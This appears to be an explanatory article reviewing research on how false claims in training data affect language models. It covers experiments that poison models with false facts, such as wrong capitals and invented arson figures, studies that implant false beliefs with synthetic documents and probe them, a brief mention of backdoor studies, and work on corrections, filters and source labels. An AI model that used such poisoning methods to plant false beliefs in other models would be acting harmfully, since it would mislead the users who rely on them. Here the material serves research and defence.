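The models learned the number and the wording largely independently. Models trained on the accurate wording, which described charges, mentioned charges in at least half of their answers, while models trained on the arrest wording never did. But even models trained on the fully accurate text gave a complete and correct account in only one of 12 answers.

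Tian and Rizoiu compare this with how people remember the gist of a story longer than its exact figures. A simpler explanation is that the test for the number is stricter. An answer must get every digit right to give the figure 183, but it can use many different phrases to say that people were arrested for arson.

The conclusion that the misleading story survives without the number is also somewhat too strong. The annotators counted answers such as "13 people were arrested for arson", but police had charged more people than that with lighting fires. The posts misled readers mainly by suggesting arson on a huge scale, and AAP FactCheck rejected the claim because the number was too high. An answer that gives 13 arrests doesn't suggest arson on that scale, although it still states an allegation of arson as fact.

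In another test, the researchers asked the models directly how many people police had charged with lighting fires. The true number was 24. About a quarter of the way through training, the models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, only three replies gave 183, but 15 of the original 22 had changed to 133. The researchers also compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true number. Replies fell on the wrong side in 78 of 96 comparisons at the earlier point and 86 at the end, even though far fewer gave 183.

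Models trained on neutral text ended with 68 wrong results out of 96, often because they also answered 133. The false posts can therefore explain only part of the 86 wrong results after training on them. After training on corrected posts, there were 48 wrong results, so the corrections helped somewhat, even though no model ended up answering 24.

### A guessing game with capital cities

Tian and Rizoiu tested a more demanding decision than applying a simple threshold. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and matched copies of those models on true ones. They then used the models' answers to play a game called Guess the Capital.

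A small version has four city cards and three questions about the capital of France. The table gives the answers that would point to each card:

| Is the capital one of these? | Paris | Berlin | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris or Rome | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paris or Madrid | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Paris or Berlin | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A fixed rule picks the card whose column differs least from the model's answers. If the model answers yes, yes, yes, the rule picks Paris, and if it answers no, no, yes, the rule picks Berlin. If a model trained on both claims answers yes, no, yes, the columns for Paris, Berlin and Rome each differ from its answers by one. The rule breaks such ties by how strongly the model favored each answer, so it can pick Rome when the model mixes the answers for Paris and Berlin.

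The model doesn't write its answers in this game. For each question, software compares the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" as continuations. Let S be the cities in the question and S′ the remaining ones:

ℓ(S) = log P(true | S) − log P(false | S)

The answer counts as yes if ℓ(S) is at least as large as ℓ(S′). Comparing the two groups cancels any general tendency to prefer the word "true".

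The actual game has eight cards and seven questions, and each question names four cities. Any two cards differ in four of the seven answers, so a single mistake cannot change the result. The false capital beats the true one only if at least three of the four questions that separate them are answered in its favor, or if two are and the tie-break also favors it.

### Direct answers and choices in the game

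In a direct test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the true and the false capital as completions of a sentence. After 1,000 false statements per country, the eight models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But the rule picked the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. The table shows five of the eight models:

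| Model | False capital in the direct test | False card, after true → false statements | Correct card, after true → false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

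Counting only false cards understates the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, of which false cards account for 10.3 and other wrong cards for the remaining 16.1.

A score of 100% in the direct test also doesn't mean the models were certain. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models were trained on 465 true statements about each country along with the 1,000 false ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give the false capital a probability of 1,000/1,465, or 0.68, and the test would count that as a false choice every time. With 500 false statements the probability would be 0.52, and these models favored the false capital in only 54.5% of cases. The result of the direct test, like the answer preference that Churina and colleagues measured, therefore depends heavily on whether a model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

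Much of the gap between the direct test and the game comes from the form of the question. The smallest Qwen2.5 model chose the false capital 100% of the time when given two candidates and 94.5% of the time when given eight. On a single question from the game that separated the true and false capitals, its answer matched the false capital on only 42.4% of boards. When it had to choose a card based on seven answers, the rate fell to 21.3%. The models had learned to complete a sentence about a country's capital much more thoroughly than to judge whether a list contained it.

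A model may also fail to use a false fact unless it writes the fact down first. Tian and Rizoiu asked one poisoned model for the currency used in the capital of Chile, and it gave the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the euro as the currency. Only four prompts passed all their checks for this test, so the test shows the effect can happen but not how common it is.

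### Correct direct answers with changed decisions

Models also switched to the false card in cases where they still favored the true capital. After 500 false statements per country, the two smaller models each favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. The smallest model switched from the correct card to the false one on 63 boards, 26 of which came from those cases. For the next larger model, it was 12 of 18. By comparison, two models trained on true statements with different seeds disagreed in this way on only about 3 boards at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next.

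The probabilities show why the direct test missed this. In the cases the smallest model still got right, the true capital's advantage in log-probability per token fell from 18.4 to 0.15, or from about 100 million times as probable to 1.16 times. In the cases it got wrong, the advantage fell by about as much, but to just below zero. An auditor who records only right and wrong answers would treat these two groups as opposites, although training had affected them almost equally.

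General benchmarks were even less informative. Tian and Rizoiu taught a larger Qwen model that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and it gave the false location on all 12 of their targeted questions. On MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, it scored about 8 points lower than the original model but only 0.2 points lower than a copy trained on accurate text about the spleen. The small second gap supports the suspicion that narrow training, rather than false content, caused much of the benchmark decline in Churina and colleagues' experiment. Only two MMLU questions are about the spleen's location, and the poisoned model answered both correctly.

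### Correcting a model after false training

For the correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced all true statements about 11 capitals with false ones. They then continued training on the true statements, using about 2.1 million tokens. For comparison, they trained other copies on an equal amount of text that did not mention the capitals. They also repeated both treatments with models that had never trained on the false statements.

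Training on text about other subjects did not remove the false answers. In a related experiment, the number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements worked much better on the direct test, where the models favored the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of cases.

In the game, however, the corrected models picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had received the same correction without the earlier false training scored 88.4%. To isolate the effect of the false history, the researchers computed

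Δ = (P_correction − P_other) − (C_correction − C_other)

P and C are the game accuracies of the poisoned and clean models after each treatment. The result was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs.

In Tian and Rizoiu's study, the poisoned models lost the ability to make good decisions while they were relearning the facts. The paper's appendix reports that these models had scored 81.1% to 93.5% in the game before the correction. The paper's conclusion that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it is therefore misleading, because it implies that the decisions were already bad before the correction.

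The rule picked a false card on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false capitals did not directly cause the collapse in game accuracy either. The corrected models answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, so they could no longer handle this kind of question. Perhaps reversing many facts in a row changed the weights enough to damage this skill. The clean models would have kept it because the correction taught them nothing new. To test this, researchers could teach a clean model the same number of unfamiliar true facts and see whether its game accuracy also collapses.

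The result may not generalize, because the evidence for the collapse comes from one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. The researchers began with nine combinations of model and subject, and six failed a preliminary test. Of the other three, only Qwen2.5 with capitals had clean models that stayed good at the game throughout.

A second version is closer to conditions on the web because it added false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction then brought the score on the direct test to 98.8%, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The false training may still have had some effect, because corrected models told to use the false capital did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for corrected models that never had the false training.

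### How deeply models hold implanted claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that false claims can affect a model's other work much more than they did in the capital game. For most tests, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents about a single false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Another language model had written the documents in formats such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

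One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether the trained model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. False but conceivable claims usually survived these challenges, while blatantly false ones, such as a wrong law of gravity, survived less often. The model used the wrong law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

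Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. These classifiers mostly labeled the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. In a stricter test, classifiers trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods distinguished all but the most plausible ones from real knowledge.

The variety of the documents may explain the difference from the capital game. Tian and Rizoiu trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on five sentence templates of 8 to 20 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500 tokens and included reasons and consequences. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it applied the false claim much more often in related tasks. The two studies also differed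 in model size and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If the same holds for web text, the reworded copies that survive deduplication could do more harm than identical ones, because they connect a false claim to more subjects. A correction that many sites repeat in the same sentence might change a model's answer to a direct question about the claim but little else. Neither experiment tested these possible effects.

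Replacing the fictional experts and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removing them, made no clear difference to how well the model learned the claim. Style and source did affect which versions Li and colleagues' models favored, but those models were given conflicting versions, while nearly all the documents here agreed. In such a one-sided corpus, a respected publisher's name might do little to help a model learn a correction.

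### What a published correction can do

The bushfire experiment is encouraging for publishers who correct an article in place, since later crawls collect the corrected text. *The Australian*, for example, changed its story to explain that its figure covered arrests since the start of 2019. But correcting the original doesn't change copies on other sites, and a separate fact check adds a page to the corpus without removing any.

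AAP FactCheck's page repeats the false claim "183 people get arrested for starting fires" word for word, while Tian and Rizoiu's corrected posts don't. Publicity can add more text that repeats a false claim. The hashtag #ArsonEmergency became even more prominent, though "in a different light", after journalists exposed a campaign behind it, The Conversation reported in January 2020. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately including labeled falsehoods, each paired with a correction, in 5% to 10% of fine-tuning tokens. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments don't test that proposal, and ordinary pages don't label each false sentence so consistently.

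The doses were also far higher than a real correction could reach. At 1.76% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, the bushfire passages would amount to 176 billion tokens, or nearly four billion posts of the same length. Slocum and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant most of their false claims, but a correction of a local news story may appear on only two or three pages. If the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus, as it did in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a smaller share could be enough, but two or three pages probably would not be.

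A correction may help sooner if a chatbot retrieves it into the prompt than if a model has to be trained on it. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct distinction between charges and other legal action into the prompt, none of the 12 answers from models trained on false posts claimed arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number. However, in Slocum and colleagues' tests, models often abandoned false claims from a prompt when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that even models trained to accept such claims gave them up more readily than claims learned from documents. Models might hold on to a true correction better, because their other knowledge may support it, but a chatbot would still have to retrieve it each time someone asks.

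## Whether filtering and source labels make models more truthful

Developers can try to limit false claims before training begins by leaving doubtful pages out of the corpus or telling the model where each page came from. Most filters are designed for purposes other than removing false claims. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores Common Crawl pages with ten classifiers and defines quality as a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining. The paper treats this as a proxy for benchmark performance, not a property of the page itself.

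### What quality filters score

Early filters for Common Crawl relied on simple rules and perplexity, according to *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), and others select pages that resemble Wikipedia. A newer approach scores pages for educational value. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Meta's Llama 3 rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5, and a classifier with 110 million parameters learned to imitate the ratings and score the rest with less computation. Other developers reuse these scores. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an openly documented training run, took pages from FineWeb-Edu with a score of at least 3, about a quarter of them, and did no further quality filtering.

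The FineWeb-Edu classifier reads up to 512 tokens of one page and doesn't compare the page's claims with any other source. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much the score depends on presentation by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia showed larger increases. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to a passing score of 3.

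Some rewritten pages may have deserved the higher score, since a clearer explanation is more educational. The rewriting model may also have changed the content by mistake. But scores rose after rewriting in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined, so a page's chances of passing the filter evidently depend on its style as well as its information.

### How a filter changes the odds of a claim

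Suppose an engineer writes that the bridge opened in 1913 and describes the dated plaque he photographed there. His page is full of typos, and the classifier gives it a 1. A travel site has copied the false year into a tidy paragraph about the bridge's history and materials, which gets a 3, so a filter with a threshold of 3 keeps only the false page.

For a whole corpus, let *f* and *t* be the numbers of false and true pages about the bridge, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of each that pass the filter. The odds of the false year become

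Odds after filtering = (f / t) × (a / b)

After deduplication, the bridge example had ten false and ten true pages. If 80% of the false pages and only 30% of the true ones pass a quality filter, eight false pages and three true ones remain, and a model that matches frequencies gives the false answer, 1931, a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.50. If the pass rates are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27. So a quality filter makes a model more truthful about a subject when the people who write well about it also get it right. That may hold for encyclopedias compared with spam, but a copied news report has professional prose whether or not its facts are correct.

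The same formula applies when developers repeat good pages instead of discarding bad ones, with *a* and *b* as the average number of repetitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes such a system, which sorts pages into fine-grained quality tiers and weights each tier differently. Its developers chose among classifiers by training models on the resulting mixtures and comparing how efficiently each used computing power. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports better results on eight common benchmark tasks after filtering. Neither computing efficiency nor benchmark results would show whether a particular false claim had become more or less prominent.

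### A filter that scores accuracy

Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, built a filter that scores factual accuracy separately from qualities such as engagement and clear structure. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts and chose the one that better met each criterion. The accuracy criterion covers correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. The researchers then trained a smaller model to score single texts so that the difference between two scores predicted GPT-4.1-mini's choice. For this they used a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind Waight and colleagues used to compare chatbots.

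The best version predicted the judge's choices on new pairs with an average accuracy of 91.7% across six criteria. This figure measures agreement with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which may itself be wrong. The judge saw only the two excerpts and its instructions, so it could recognize that a page named the wrong capital of France, but it would have to judge a claim about an unfamiliar bridge by how plausible the text sounds. If the judge had learned the false year in its own training, it would mark down the accurate page, which would be another form of circular fact check.

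Garrod and colleagues then trained small models on web text selected with these scores. On average across nine benchmarks, the models did better than a model trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu text. Most of the gain came from particular tasks, and the researchers did only one training run per mixture. The average can't show what the accuracy score contributed. To find out, researchers would need to filter one corpus with and without that score, keep everything else the same, and test the models on false claims that the unfiltered corpus contained.

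### Poor text and false text

Filtering also removes text that a model could have learned from. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample worked best after enough passes through the data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the entire archive would become better than training on the output of one common filter at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so filters are still useful.

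In further experiments, Mohri and colleagues added random strings of letters, or real pages with their words shuffled, to the training data. Small models got worse, but large ones learned to handle this text and even benefited from the shuffled pages. The researchers suggest that a large model can process recognizable junk separately, so that it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from ordinary text.

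A well-written false page offers no such signal. The researchers expect that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The other three subjects had similar or larger gaps.

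Those numbers are reassuring for textbook facts, which many people write about independently, but they provide little evidence about obscure topics, where a few copies can outnumber the accurate pages. The main experiments also measured how well models predict text. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the full archive may learn some inaccuracies.

A widely publicized study from October 2025 came to a gloomier conclusion about poor text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the training of four models on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways:

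- By engagement, junk meant posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had over 100 tokens and no such reactions.
- By content, junk meant posts that GPT-4o-mini judged superficial or sensational, including conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims.

When told to reason step by step, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 57.2% of a set of difficult science questions after training on the popular short posts, compared with 72.1% after training on control posts. The version trained on popular posts was also worse at finding information in long texts and more willing to follow harmful instructions. It gave most of its wrong science answers without any reasoning, as one might expect after training on very short texts.

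None of the benchmarks measured truthfulness. The science questions test some factual knowledge, but Xing and colleagues didn't check whether the models had adopted any claim from the posts. The engagement definition covers short, popular posts whether or not they are true. The content definition comes closer to misinformation, and its effects were generally smaller. With that definition, Llama's science score returned to the level of the control once 20% of the text consisted of control posts. The study is therefore evidence that the form of training text affects reasoning, but it doesn't show whether models adopt false claims from the posts they are trained on.

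### TildeOpen and Russian state propaganda

If style is a poor guide to accuracy, a developer can filter by origin instead. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. They removed Russian propaganda from the training data in two steps, and to their knowledge nobody had done this for a language model before.

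First, Bergmanis and colleagues used public lists and their own to block web addresses in every language. The blocked sites included the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. The researchers regard excluding sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

They still found strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content in the remaining Russian text. This is unsurprising if official wording spreads in Russian as it does in Chinese, where most of it appeared outside known government and news domains. To remove this content, they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with a topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of all Russian documents.

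They treat Russian differently because Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a sentence of up to 15 years, and the state has extended its ban on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Russian text on these subjects is therefore more likely to repeat the official view than text from countries where people can disagree openly.

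An invented example shows how this could help. Suppose 100 Russian pages discuss an event in the war, 90 with a false official account and ten with an accurate one, while 50 pages in other languages include five with the false account and 45 with the accurate one. The false account appears on 63% of all 150 pages. If the filter deletes every Russian page on the subject, that falls to 10%. Pooling the pages this way assumes that the model combines what it learns across languages, which Churina and colleagues found to be only partly true. After the deletion, the model may therefore have little information to draw on when somebody asks about the event in Russian.

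The main objection to the method is that it deletes accurate pages too. The filter in the example removed all ten, because a topic model groups texts by subject and can't distinguish an exiled journalist's report from a ministry's statement. Somebody also had to decide which subjects were suspect, and a government could use the same technique to delete criticism of itself. Bergmanis and colleagues partly accept these objections, writing that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuances, for example from public discussion in forums.

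Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train a second model without the filter, and they did no formal evaluation of safety or political bias. Their benchmarks covered grammar, reading comprehension and school knowledge. They warn that the model may still sometimes reproduce Russian propaganda. A cheaper test would be to continue training a small model on Russian text with and without the deleted 5%, then ask both versions about the war.

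Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the corpora for Olmo 3. Left-leaning documents were 1.77 times as common as right-leaning ones in the broad pretraining mix and 1.66 times as common in the smaller, more heavily filtered mix that followed, so filtering for quality hardly changed the balance. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the training data at 0.88. A stance on taxes or migration isn't true or false, and a correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' views. Still, developers have reason to expect that a filter aimed at one side of a political subject would affect the models' answers.

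### What a source label could teach

Source labels let a model distinguish doubtful pages from reliable ones while keeping both in the corpus. In the simplest version, each page's training text begins with its web address. The model can then learn what each site tends to publish, including the year it gives for the bridge.

This doesn't by itself make the model prefer the accurate sites. Let P(s) be the share of pages about the bridge from site *s*. A model that matches frequencies and gets a question without any address will average over the sites:

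P(1931) = Σ P(s) × P(1931 | s)

With forty false pages and ten true ones, the result is still 0.8. The label helps only if a developer puts a trusted address in front of the question, or if the model is trained to learn more from some sources than from others. An address also doesn't show whether a page was copied, so forty sites with the same report would get forty different labels.

Most experiments with labels in pretraining have tested whether they speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training and omitted it for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and found that only addresses helped. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model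 trained on 100 billion in average score on nine tasks. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores can also help if they are fine-grained enough, but that combining them with addresses brings no further gain. These average scores don't show whether the models learned which sites are reliable.

### Learning to trust a source

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested trust more directly. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that an alias such as "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, mixed with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which acted as source labels. Statements with the first label always agreed with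 the answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second never did.

The researchers then trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two labels, without any questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better if their statements had carried the reliable label. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models. The training objective did not directly reward trusting the new statements. The model had apparently learned from earlier text to absorb more from later statements with the reliable label.

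The preference grew stronger as the label became a better guide to accuracy. When 95% of the statements with the label were true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true statements from the other source. A good reputation can help an error spread, as a newspaper's name did for the story of the invented toaster inventor. It remains unexplained why a third label, which the model had never seen, did better than the reliable one when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for.

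"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could count as reliable if enough text seems to support them. Li and colleagues' later experiment with invented newspapers fits this warning, since their model favored whichever group of newspapers other texts had repeated more often. Both studies used artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the next step is to test real pretraining text.

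Models trained on ordinary data seem to associate some news brands with credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports this for eight outlets in models that process both images and text. The models' preferences correlated with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose judgments are disputed, but differed from them in places. The researchers point out that someone could exploit such a preference by attaching a trusted name to false content.

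Developers can also assess sources when a chatbot answers, without changing its weights. In a small preliminary test for *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 85.03 to 85.19, which is too small a gain to show that the ratings helped. If the score is a percentage of questions, the gain is about one question in 600.

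### TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular false belief, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

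That finding surprised many people because larger models did better on most other tests, but it makes sense if models repeat claims about as often as the claims appear in their training text. A larger model reproduces a common misconception more faithfully, while a small one may give a vague or irrelevant reply that contains no falsehood. The researchers also put the largest version of GPT-3 at a disadvantage by dropping many of the questions it answered correctly in trials. The models tested had little or no post-training, so the result doesn't mean that larger assistants today are less truthful than smaller ones.

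The benchmark has several weaknesses. One is that a model can get a high score by declining to answer. An appendix to *PruneCD* (2025) explains that the answer "I have no comment" gets full marks for truthfulness and none for informativeness. If the model adds a short reason for its uncertainty, it can get full marks for both. Llama 3.1 8B often did this with the paper's method for choosing words, which got the highest combined score of the methods compared. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed another weakness: a few simple rules could pick the correct option in a multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time without using the question.

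TruthfulQA also covers a fixed list of well-known misconceptions, and later models may have trained on its published answers. Bergmanis and colleagues note that it exists only in English, so it would have been little use for testing TildeOpen in its other languages.

Newer benchmarks each test a narrower part of truthfulness. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, contains more than 4,000 short factual questions and counts wrong answers separately from refusals, so it doesn't reward evasive replies. However, it tests whether a model knows a fact, not whether it resists a popular error. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gives a model a page from an untrustworthy source, labeled with its address, and checks whether the model declines to copy the answer from it. This measures how a model handles retrieved text rather than what it learned in pretraining.

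### What post-training can correct

Post-training can reduce common misconceptions and teach a model to admit uncertainty. But training on verified facts isn't always the best way to make a model more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning examples filtered by checking each claim against documents with examples filtered by the model's own judgments of which claims were correct. The examples filtered by the model's judgments contained more errors, yet the model trained on them wrote more accurate text. Perhaps training on facts a model hasn't already learned encourages it to guess.

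Other effects of pretraining are harder to remove. Xing and colleagues gave the model trained on popular short posts 50,000 examples of instructions with good answers, almost five times as many tokens as the posts contained. Its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. Ceron and colleagues found that the correlation between political stances in the data and in the models also persisted through post-training.

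Developers can correct a misconception about knuckles because it is well known enough to appear on lists of common misconceptions. Post-training could also teach a model to say it is unsure what year a bridge opened. But before developers could teach it the correct year, 1913, somebody would have to notice the error and find the plaque.
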